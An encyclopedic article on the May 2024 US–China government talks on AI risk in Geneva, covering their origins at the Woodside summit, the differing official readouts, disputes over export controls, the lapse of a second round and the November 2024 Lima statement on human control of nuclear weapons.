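# The May 2024 US–China talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva and what came of them

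## From the Woodside summit to an agreed date, November 2023 to May 2024

On 14 May 2024, officials from the United States and China met in Geneva to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It was the first session of a dialogue that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up six months earlier, at a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. The two governments published separate accounts of the session and never announced a second one. Biden and Xi reached one further understanding on AI, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, they announced that the two governments would resume official talks on AI. That September, they set up a new dialogue, separate from the Geneva one.

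The two governments met in private in Geneva and produced no joint text. Outsiders know about the meeting mostly from each government's readout (its own published summary, which the other side has not approved) and from what officials told journalists before and afterwards.

### Why the two governments wanted to talk, and what stood in the way

Both governments regarded AI as crucial to national security and economic growth, and by late 2023 both had begun to regulate it. China issued detailed rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, in July 2023. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

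In NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024), a senior American official made an old argument from arms control, that intense competition needs intense diplomacy to lower the risk of miscalculation, and said this was especially true of AI. Another American official told Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that other countries would take Washington's approach to AI safety more seriously if they saw it dealing seriously with China. The newspaper's report, Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, is the fullest account of the American briefing.

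Chinese motives are harder to document, because Chinese officials said much less in public. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Han that Beijing expected to gain insight and influence from international discussions, and wanted to look like a responsible power. A more generous account comes from the American side, in a recollection given two years after the Geneva meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he believed Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, authorised the talks because they were convinced that the technology required some cooperation. He thought they felt far less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

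The largest obstacle was American export controls on computer chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. It tightened the controls in October 2023, about a month before the summit, partly to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall under the first limits. The United States was concerned that China would put the technology to military use, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The controls made diplomacy awkward because the United States was inviting China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to limit China's ability to build it. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" American initiatives to restrict a capability as a trap.

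Also in October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and coercive measures that obstruct other countries' access to the technology. It does not name the United States, but US export controls are the obvious target. According to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, by Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), the initiative's lead author was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

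The two countries did have some common ground. At the start of November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, along with about two dozen other governments. The signatories agreed that advanced AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together on the risks. The declaration was not binding, but by signing it China accepted AI safety as a proper subject for diplomacy two weeks before Xi met Biden. In March 2024, China also co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. It did not join the political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had been promoting since February 2023.

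Experts outside government had been talking for longer, in what diplomats call "track II" meetings, as opposed to official "track I" talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track II dialogue on AI and national security for about seven years, according to *From Geneva* by Hass and Edelman (2026), who both take part in it. R. David Edelman argues that the format lets participants try out ideas that governments remain free to disown.

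In July and October 2023, people from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva, including representatives of Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, citing unnamed sources. The accounts in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* and Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) both come from that report. The Chinese embassy in Washington acknowledged in general terms that experts from the two countries were discussing AI. It is unclear how much of this reached the officials who later went to Geneva.

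### What the leaders agreed at Woodside

Days before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post (*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*), citing two unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to renounce the use of AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. That would have been a much bigger agreement than the one the summit produced. BNN Bloomberg (2023) repeated the claim but credited it to the Post, so it did not provide independent confirmation.

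Other reporting pointed to a smaller outcome. On a White House *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), one official would say only that AI might come up, and another warned against expecting a long list of outcomes. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). The same article reports that two days before the summit, the State Department disclosed that it had removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its own political declaration, because the sentence might have kept some states from endorsing the text. If that pledge was too much for a voluntary declaration among willing countries, Xi was unlikely to agree to it easily. The best forecast was Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set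 up a channel for talks* (2023), whose headline, published the day before the leaders met, was correct.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. At his press conference that evening, Biden put AI third, after cooperation against fentanyl and the return of direct military contacts. He said experts from the two sides would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues" and work out what was useful, what was dangerous and what was acceptable (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023).

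The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions AI several times, nearly always as something to cooperate on. Xi names it as a field of common interest, along with climate change. The account also reports Biden saying that the United States is ready to strengthen cooperation with China on AI, a remark that does not appear in the White House version. The presidents agree near the end to promote "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including government talks on AI. The account gives no purpose for those talks and never uses the words "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI.

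Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who wrote the AI part of the commentary by Huang and colleagues, called the Chinese statement the vaguer of the two. It is vaguer about the purpose of the talks, but both statements record the agreement to hold government talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also published a separate item on that agreement alone, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Neither statement gave a date, an agenda, a level of seniority or a lead ministry.

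Both governments also described their dispute over technology in their accounts of the meeting. According to the Chinese ministry, Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions. The White House wrote that the United States would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security. Neither account connected this dispute to the AI talks.

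Neither readout contains the predicted pledge or mentions AI in autonomous weapons or nuclear command. investingLive's *China's Xi says he has no plans of China military action* (2023) lists points from a senior US official, who said after the summit that the two sides were not yet ready for a declaration or framework on AI. investingLive is a market-news site and a weak source by itself, but a New York Times passage quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* similarly reported that the leaders set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command and that Sullivan was to keep raising it with Wang. The Post's sources may have been describing what Washington hoped for. A statement on nuclear weapons came a year later, in Lima, but it did not cover drones.

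### Six months to a date

The other two promises from Woodside moved faster. The countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December 2023 and defence officials met at the Pentagon in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Those channels had existed before and only needed reopening. The AI talks had no precedent, and both sides faced difficulties.

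The Washington Times (2023) reported the day after the summit that the plan had drawn criticism in the United States from people who thought Beijing could not be trusted on AI rules. In China, it was unclear who would speak for the government. Sheehan pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration wrote the domestic regulations, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to the British summit, and that the leadership had sent mixed messages about which of them was in charge abroad. In the end, American officials named two other bodies before the meeting, the foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

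Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in late January 2024 and discussed holding the AI dialogue in the spring. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April and reviewed progress on the Woodside agreements, including the AI talks. The White House mentions this call in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) from Lima. Later in April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken went to Beijing, where he and Wang agreed to hold the first formal talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Both governments announced the date on 13 May, one day before the meeting.

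It is hard to judge how well the two governments had prepared. US officials told Han that the two sides had held several conversations about the agenda. But in 2026 Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former US official who handled China policy, called the Biden-era attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". Hass said each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. Hass had left government by the time of the meeting and gave no details of the preparations, but the two governments did describe the talks somewhat differently in public statements in the days before.

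### What each side said the talks were for

American officials, speaking anonymously, told reporters by telephone on Friday 10 May that the talks would be about risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems. Each side would explain how it understood risk and safety, how it dealt with the risks at home and how it saw international governance. The Americans planned to describe their requirements for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies, according to AP's *China and US envoys will hold first top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024).

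The US officials expected no joint statement and had no "particular deliverables" in mind. They ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, meaning research on the most advanced models. On the chip rules, one official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The administration was evidently addressing its critics at home as well as Beijing, since a meeting at which the United States could give nothing away was easier to defend.

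One of the officials also complained that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and national security sectors, in many cases in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The officials named no particular systems or incidents. When a reporter asked whether Washington would give priority to keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, the official expected a discussion of "the full range of risks" and declined to say more. Zhao did not expect the meeting to go deeply into military uses.

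On the Monday, the White House announced talks on "AI risk and safety", at which the two governments would exchange views on the risks of advanced systems. It added that both leaders had noted the need to address those risks at Woodside. This matched the American readout of the summit, but the Chinese readout had not attributed that view to Xi.

China's foreign ministry said the two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", according to *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published by the state news agency Xinhua. The first two items overlap with the American list. Global governance was also the subject of Xi's October initiative, which objected to countries obstructing others' access to AI. The third item was broad enough to cover anything either side wanted to raise, including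 the American complaint about China's uses of AI and the Chinese complaint about chips.

Observers had some idea of how Beijing would use that opening. Before Woodside, Bill Bishop, a journalist who writes a newsletter on China, suggested that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", according to Semafor. In April 2024 the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that China would prefer to discuss developing AI cooperatively, whereas the United States cared mainly about managing high-risk frontier models. If those readings were right, the Americans had ruled out progress on both of China's main interests four days before the delegations met.

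## The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 and its two official accounts

The two delegations, each with about nine officials, met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). It also reported that both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Each government published its own summary the next day. Neither summary gives the length of the meeting or mentions nuclear weapons.

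### Who was in the room

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, a post that covers AI.

The Department of Commerce also sent officials. Commerce runs the export controls on chips and also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up to test advanced models. The American readout does not name the Commerce officials or their offices, so it is unclear which of these two responsibilities they were in Geneva to represent.

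Yang Tao led the Chinese side, as the South China Morning Post reported. Yang headed the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States. Five other Chinese bodies took part:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs national research policy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which also has a large say in industrial policy.
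- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, electronics and software companies.
- The Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that coordinates foreign policy across the ministries. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, also ran this office.

The Chinese delegation drew on more bodies than the foreign ministry and the NDRC, the only two that Dou (2024) could name in the Washington Post on the eve of the talks. Its makeup also partly settled who would speak for China on AI abroad. The foreign ministry took that role, while the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, which had competing claims to the subject, also attended.

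Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. If the delegations discussed military uses of AI or nuclear weapons, they did so without the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army, unless either sent someone the readouts don't mention.

### The two readouts compared

NSC spokesperson Adrienne Watson issued the American readout, which the White House has since archived. The Chinese readout appeared on the WeChat account of Yang's department. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published the Chinese text beside an English translation. A day later, the Chinese government's website carried an English version from the state broadcaster CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

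| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI risk and safety" | Risks of AI technology, global governance, and other issues of concern to each side |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| View of risk | AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to enjoy its benefits | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
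| Global governance | More "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations as the main channel; a global framework and standards with broad support |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Shared finding | None | Both sides see opportunities and risks in AI |
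| Next step | The United States affirms the need for open lines of communication | Both sides recommit to what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The American text does not mention any Chinese protest, and the Chinese text does not mention the accusation of misuse or any reply to it.

The only joint finding, that AI brings both opportunities and risks, appears in the Chinese account. It was no advance, because both governments had already gone further in the Bletchley Declaration.

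In their accounts, the two governments also made only weak commitments about what should happen next. The United States spoke only for itself. China described both sides as committed to the results of the Woodside summit, where the leaders' only agreement on AI had been to hold talks. Neither government mentioned a second session or a date. Geopolitechs nonetheless concluded soon after the meeting that a second round was likely, because both sides had signalled that they wanted to keep talking.

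The two governments differed in substance over the role of the United Nations. The Chinese wanted it to be the main place where governments work out a framework and standards for AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that giving the organisation a leading role could sideline the United States. The Americans were apparently happy for the United Nations to endorse principles, since their readout's phrases "safe, secure and trustworthy" and "sustainable development" come from the American-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024.

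Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an analysis from May 2026, adds that Washington seemed wary of firm words such as "rules" and "standards" and preferred to speak of consensus. That is true of the American readout, but a few days earlier, in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a US official hoped to find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries".

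Translation accounts for some of the apparent differences. Both Geopolitechs and the state-run Global Times rendered *gezi guanqie*, "of concern to each side", as "mutual concern", which suggests that the two sides shared the same concerns, but the Chinese means only that each side could raise its own. Translations of China's protest about American policy also vary in strength, from "restrictions and pressure" in Geopolitechs to "restrictions and repression" in CGTN. The Chinese word translated as "pressure" or "repression", *daya*, is harsh, and "suppression" is probably closer to it than "pressure".

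### What counted as a risk

Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that the US side was focused on "how both sides define risk and safety here", according to Dou. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) noted that the two countries had not yet agreed on what it meant to use AI safely. Nothing in the readouts suggests that they agreed in Geneva. Neither readout names a technical hazard, such as an AI system that carries out cyberattacks or helps someone make a biological weapon.

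Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Americans, who emphasized advanced systems, had come for a detailed conversation about the most extreme harms AI could cause. The American readout also includes the complaint about misuse, which concerns what governments and other people do with AI that may be working as intended.

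The Chinese readout refers to AI technology in general, without singling out advanced systems. It describes a broader exchange, in which each side also explained what it was doing to make AI serve economic and social development. The American readout also mentions development, but as a benefit that depends on safety, while the Chinese side treated helping AI to develop as one of the subjects of the talks.

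The vocabulary made matters harder, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, warned in September 2026 that the two governments can use the same words for different aims. He wrote that terms such as "security" and "controllability" may refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's own technology and national security against foreign threats. His example is a speech Xi gave in July 2026, but the ambiguity is older. In May 2024, the Reuters report in TechCentral noted that Chinese authorities were stressing the country's need for its own "controllable" AI.

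If "controllable" includes being safe from a foreign supplier cutting off chips, then American export controls are an AI risk. No Chinese official is on record making that argument in Geneva, but it would explain why Chinese officials might see the chip rules as relevant to the talks when the Americans saw them as a separate issue.

### What the Americans meant by misuse

The public record on this point is one sentence in the readout and an official's complaint at the 10 May briefing about China's civilian, military and security uses of AI. Watson did not say what kind of misuse the United States meant or who else was responsible, although the word "including" implies that China was not the only offender.

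Anything more specific is inference by outsiders. As background, Keaten and Chan described China's surveillance system, which includes street cameras and tracks citizens through chat apps and mobile phones. They also reported that some American lawmakers feared China could back the use of AI-generated deepfakes to spread political disinformation, and added that China had passed laws against manipulative AI fakery while the United States had not. Geopolitechs wrote in 2026 that "misuse" probably referred to surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights.

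These are reasonable guesses, since American politicians had been raising such issues in public. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had pointed to surveillance and facial recognition when arguing that Washington should take the lead on AI law. But the guesses only partly fit the officials' complaint, which was about harm to American and allied security. Surveillance of Chinese citizens inside China is a poor example of such harm. Military systems, espionage and interference in elections abroad would be better ones. The readout does not show whether the delegation raised all of these issues or only some.

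### Why China brought up American restrictions

The Chinese readout does not name chips or export controls either. Keaten and Chan linked the complaint to the Commerce Department's chip rules, which Beijing had attacked before, and to an order Biden signed in August 2023 to restrict American investment in China's AI industry. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, also thought the complaint was about the department's export controls. This reading is almost certainly right, because few other American policies fit the description.

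The subject was hard to avoid, even in talks about cooperation on risk, because Reuters had reported earlier in May that the Biden administration was planning to put guardrails on the most advanced American AI models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT, to keep them from China and Russia. RSIS noted that such limits would add to the chip controls and to proposals to restrict China's access to cloud computing, which lets customers rent computing power remotely.

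Both governments also seem to have set aside time for complaints. According to Xinhua, the two sides had agreed on the wording of the agenda, including the item on "other issues of respective concern". An American official used nearly the same phrase at the briefing, NY1 reported, calling the talks a chance to communicate directly "on respective areas of concern". The Americans had ruled out negotiating over their technology policies but were still open to hearing objections to them.

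Chinese scholars argued more fully that the restrictions were part of the subject. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said that China wanted stable relations with the United States so that AI would benefit everyone, and that its delegates had therefore pointed out inappropriate American actions. Li accused the United States of using AI as a weapon to keep its own lead and hold China back. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought the official's remarks at the briefing and the administration's plans showed that American hardliners would not change their attitude. That evening the newspaper also ran a commentary, *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024), whose title is blunter than anything in the ministry's readout. These opinions appeared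 in state media, so they show what Beijing was content to have people read, which may differ from what its delegates argued in private.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put a more careful version of the case in May 2026. A digest of Chinese expert opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, quotes Cai as warning that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. Cai also said that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. On this view, Beijing would be unwise to discuss the dangers of AI without discussing the restrictions, because the Americans could use any danger that China acknowledged to justify another restriction. Cai was writing two years after Geneva and does not speak for the government, but this worry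 resembles the fear of a trap that Jake Sullivan saw in Chinese officials.

The American officials who defended the controls saw them as protection against military misuse. In their view, relaxing them in return for safety would have meant giving up enforceable controls for unenforceable promises. Singer wrote that such a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024, but did not say who had proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva, and neither readout mentions an offer.

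Keeping the subjects apart also made practical sense. Kimmel notes that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels, and thinks they should stay there. This was difficult in Geneva because Commerce officials attended the meeting, and Yang's delegation could hardly have been expected to ignore them.

### Later accounts of the session

American critics have since complained that the two sides sent the wrong people to talk to each other. The closest to a first-hand account comes from Rush Doshi, a former NSC official. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Doshi told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that Beijing had limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. The Decoder describes him as the leader of the negotiations at the time, but neither readout mentions him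 and both name Chhabra and Center as the senior Americans, so he may have been referring to the wider diplomacy around the talks.

Singer also complains that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts, and adds that the Chinese experts wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a "mismatch" that veered into politics and trade. They also write that it focused on military applications of AI. Neither readout supports that claim, and it seems inconsistent with the absence of both defence ministries from the published lists. None of the three writers claims to have attended the meeting.

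The published lists support only part of this criticism. A foreign ministry department led the Chinese delegation, but both readouts also name technical agencies, including the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, which together handled much of China's AI research policy and regulation. The American leaders, Chhabra and Center, held policy posts in national security and diplomacy, so the two sides' leaders were perhaps less different than the critics suggest. The critics may still be right about the other delegates, since an agency can send a diplomat from its international office as easily as an engineer, but outsiders cannot check this without the delegates' names.

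Geopolitechs argues that each government chose a suitable leader for the meeting it had in mind, an explanation that doesn't depend on either side lacking expertise. In its view, China treated the talks as part of a broader effort to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate change, so it put its America department in charge and had the technical agencies support it, whereas the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. This fits with Ryan Hass of Brookings saying that the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

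Some American frustration also reflects long experience with China. Kimmel writes that past efforts at dialogue had "devolved into energetic airings of grievances", but does not describe the Geneva session itself. Geneva evidently included some of this, since a complaint from each side is on the record, but the talks lasted seven hours, which left time for much else.

Chinese officials do not appear to have answered the criticism of their delegation directly. The closest thing to a response is a second-hand account from July 2026, when the two governments were preparing new talks. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that China was now seeking technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. The report gave no reason for the change. Beijing may have accepted that the format had failed, or it may have become more worried about the technology since Geneva.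 Singer believes Beijing had become more worried, and points to China's growing investment in AI safety, including tests for extreme risks that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed since the meeting.

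## Why no second round followed, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, May 2024 to January 2025

The two governments came closest to arranging a second session in late August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing. He met Wang Yi on 27 and 28 August and Xi on 29 August. Each side again published its own account, and this time China's was more specific about AI.

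### What the governments said in August 2024

In *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), China's foreign ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed on a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time", a phrase that committed neither side to a date. The ministry listed the talks alongside a video call between regional commanders of the two militaries.

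According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan and Wang discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk. The readout did not mention a second round. Sullivan went slightly further at a press conference on the 29th, saying that the discussions had covered "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024).

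A reporter from The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, then asked what the administration hoped to achieve with China before January. Sullivan named progress against the drug trade and closer military contacts, and added that there were other issues to deal with. He did not mention AI. This suggests that a second round was not among his first priorities, though one answer at a press conference is weak evidence.

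Neither government announced a date for a second round. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, both governments described their dialogue on AI so far as candid and constructive, but neither mentioned another session. Their regional commanders had been in contact by then, and both governments welcomed that contact.

A second formal session before Biden left office is very unlikely. Governments can meet without announcing it, but people on both sides have since written as if Geneva was the only session. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, mentions a single session devoted to AI risks. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US Should Advance AI Safety Together", 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University dates the last official AI dialogue to May 2024 and says the two countries held no formal talks on AI in the following two years. Officials must have had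 less formal contact, though, to negotiate the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and they did so out of public view.

### Competing explanations

Neither government appears to have given a public reason for the lapse. Most explanations come from former American officials and analysts, and many date from 2026, when Washington was debating whether to resume talks.

The most common American explanation is that China cared more about chips than about the dangers of AI. Four people who attended the Geneva talks gave a more direct account than Rush Doshi's to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The newspaper did not give their names or nationality, though they describe the meeting from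 the American side. Their account is much gloomier than what the governments said publicly at the time. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, published by China-US Focus in June 2024, reported that both governments expressed satisfaction at the chance to talk.

China kept objecting to the US export controls. In August, Wang urged Sullivan to end American "suppression" of China in trade, science and technology, and argued that governments must set clear limits on what counts as national security in economic affairs. Sullivan defended the administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Xi attacked that phrase in Lima, and Biden defended the policy again. On 2 December the administration extended the controls to more chip-making equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, a week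 before leaving office, it announced limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world.

The timing does not fit the idea that anger over chip restrictions ended the talks. Wang complained about the restrictions in the same meetings where, according to his ministry, the two sides agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". Xi complained about them in the same meeting at which he accepted the statement on nuclear weapons. The December and January rules came too late to explain why nobody had met in the autumn. The controls may well have made Beijing slower to name a date, which the agreement had left open.

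The Chinese account dates the lapse later and implicitly blames Washington. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the "scheduled" second round never reached the agenda after Trump's second administration took office. "Scheduled" is too strong for a meeting without a public date, but the August record partly supports this account, since Beijing announced the agreement to meet again. The Fudan analysis does not account for the almost five months between that agreement and Trump's inauguration, when China could have proposed a date as easily as the United States.

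Fudan's analysts also see the chip question differently from the Americans, calling it the most "readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere in talking about AI. Anyone can see whether Washington grants an export licence, but a promise to develop AI responsibly is hard to check. If Chinese officials thought this way in 2024, they raised export controls in Geneva to test whether the Americans were sincere about cooperation, and did not see this as changing the subject.

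Other Americans doubted China's intentions more than its priorities. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe China's claims to be uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He thought China was behind in the race to build AGI because it lacked computing power, not by choice. The newspaper described a resulting worry that Beijing might win concessions by pleading that it was behind, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

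Sullivan was more inclined to believe the Chinese. He thought they found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract" because they were less convinced than the Americans that AGI was coming. He also wrote in January 2026 that although Geneva produced no significant results, both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. That is hard to reconcile with a Chinese delegation that dismissed American concerns. But Sullivan had a stake in the dialogue and was by then arguing for a new one, so he may have overstated what the talks achieved. Despite American doubts, he was working towards another round in August 2024, so it is hard to argue that Washington had given up on the talks.

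The disagreement over the agenda, which Ryan Hass and Geopolitechs both stress, remained in August. Sullivan still spoke of "AI safety and risk talks" and the Chinese ministry of "governmental talks on AI", much as they had before Geneva. However, there is no public sign that the two sides negotiated an agenda for a second round, so they may never have discussed one in enough detail to disagree.

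The remaining possible explanation is the American election of 5 November. Sullivan said in Beijing that the two sides had not specifically discussed it, but that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as "sensitive periods". His visit came only ten weeks before the vote. After the vote, China had little reason to send a large delegation to meet officials who were about to lose their jobs. The Lima statement shows that Beijing would still do some business with them, but the presidents could approve that sentence at a meeting they were holding anyway. The election does not explain why nothing happened between May and August.

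The evidence suggests that both governments were willing to meet again but were in no hurry, and then ran out of time. The dispute over chips and uncertainty about the purpose of the talks probably made it easier to postpone a second round.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In the meantime, the two governments were cooperating on AI in New York. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution, which China co-sponsored, on 21 March 2024. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution, which the United States co-sponsored, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote.

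Each government led a resolution on the subject it cared about most. The American text is mainly about making AI systems "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the Chinese text is mainly about access to the technology, which was also a theme of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Supporting the other's text committed neither government to much, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and neither of these required the United States to sell chips to China. The American resolution also excluded military AI.

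Even so, the exchange is evidence that relations over AI did not break down after Geneva. The United States backed the Chinese resolution less than seven weeks after the two sides had complained about each other there. China had supported the American resolution two months before the talks, so its support cannot have resulted from them. The two governments could evidently cooperate on AI without a dialogue of their own, at least on general principles that well over a hundred other countries also supported.

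### The pledge that Washington wanted China to match

In July 2022, more than two years before the Lima statement, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

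American officials then tried to bring in China and Russia, the other two nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from them, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia. China did not make one, and in September it declined to endorse a document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. A reporter later described the document to Sullivan as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches.

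Sullivan has said agreement was difficult for two reasons. Chinese officials were sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a deal with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

According to the White House readout of 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" must be maintained. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

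China published two accounts of the Lima meeting. The main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces beside the American one, contains the nuclear sentence but omits the sentence on military AI. Like the Chinese account of Woodside, it also omits the need to address AI risks and improve safety. Both points appear in a longer summary by a foreign ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which follows the American paragraph on AI almost clause by clause. The two governments had written very different accounts of the Geneva talks, and the close match after Lima suggests that officials had settled the wording in advance, even though the presidents signed nothing.

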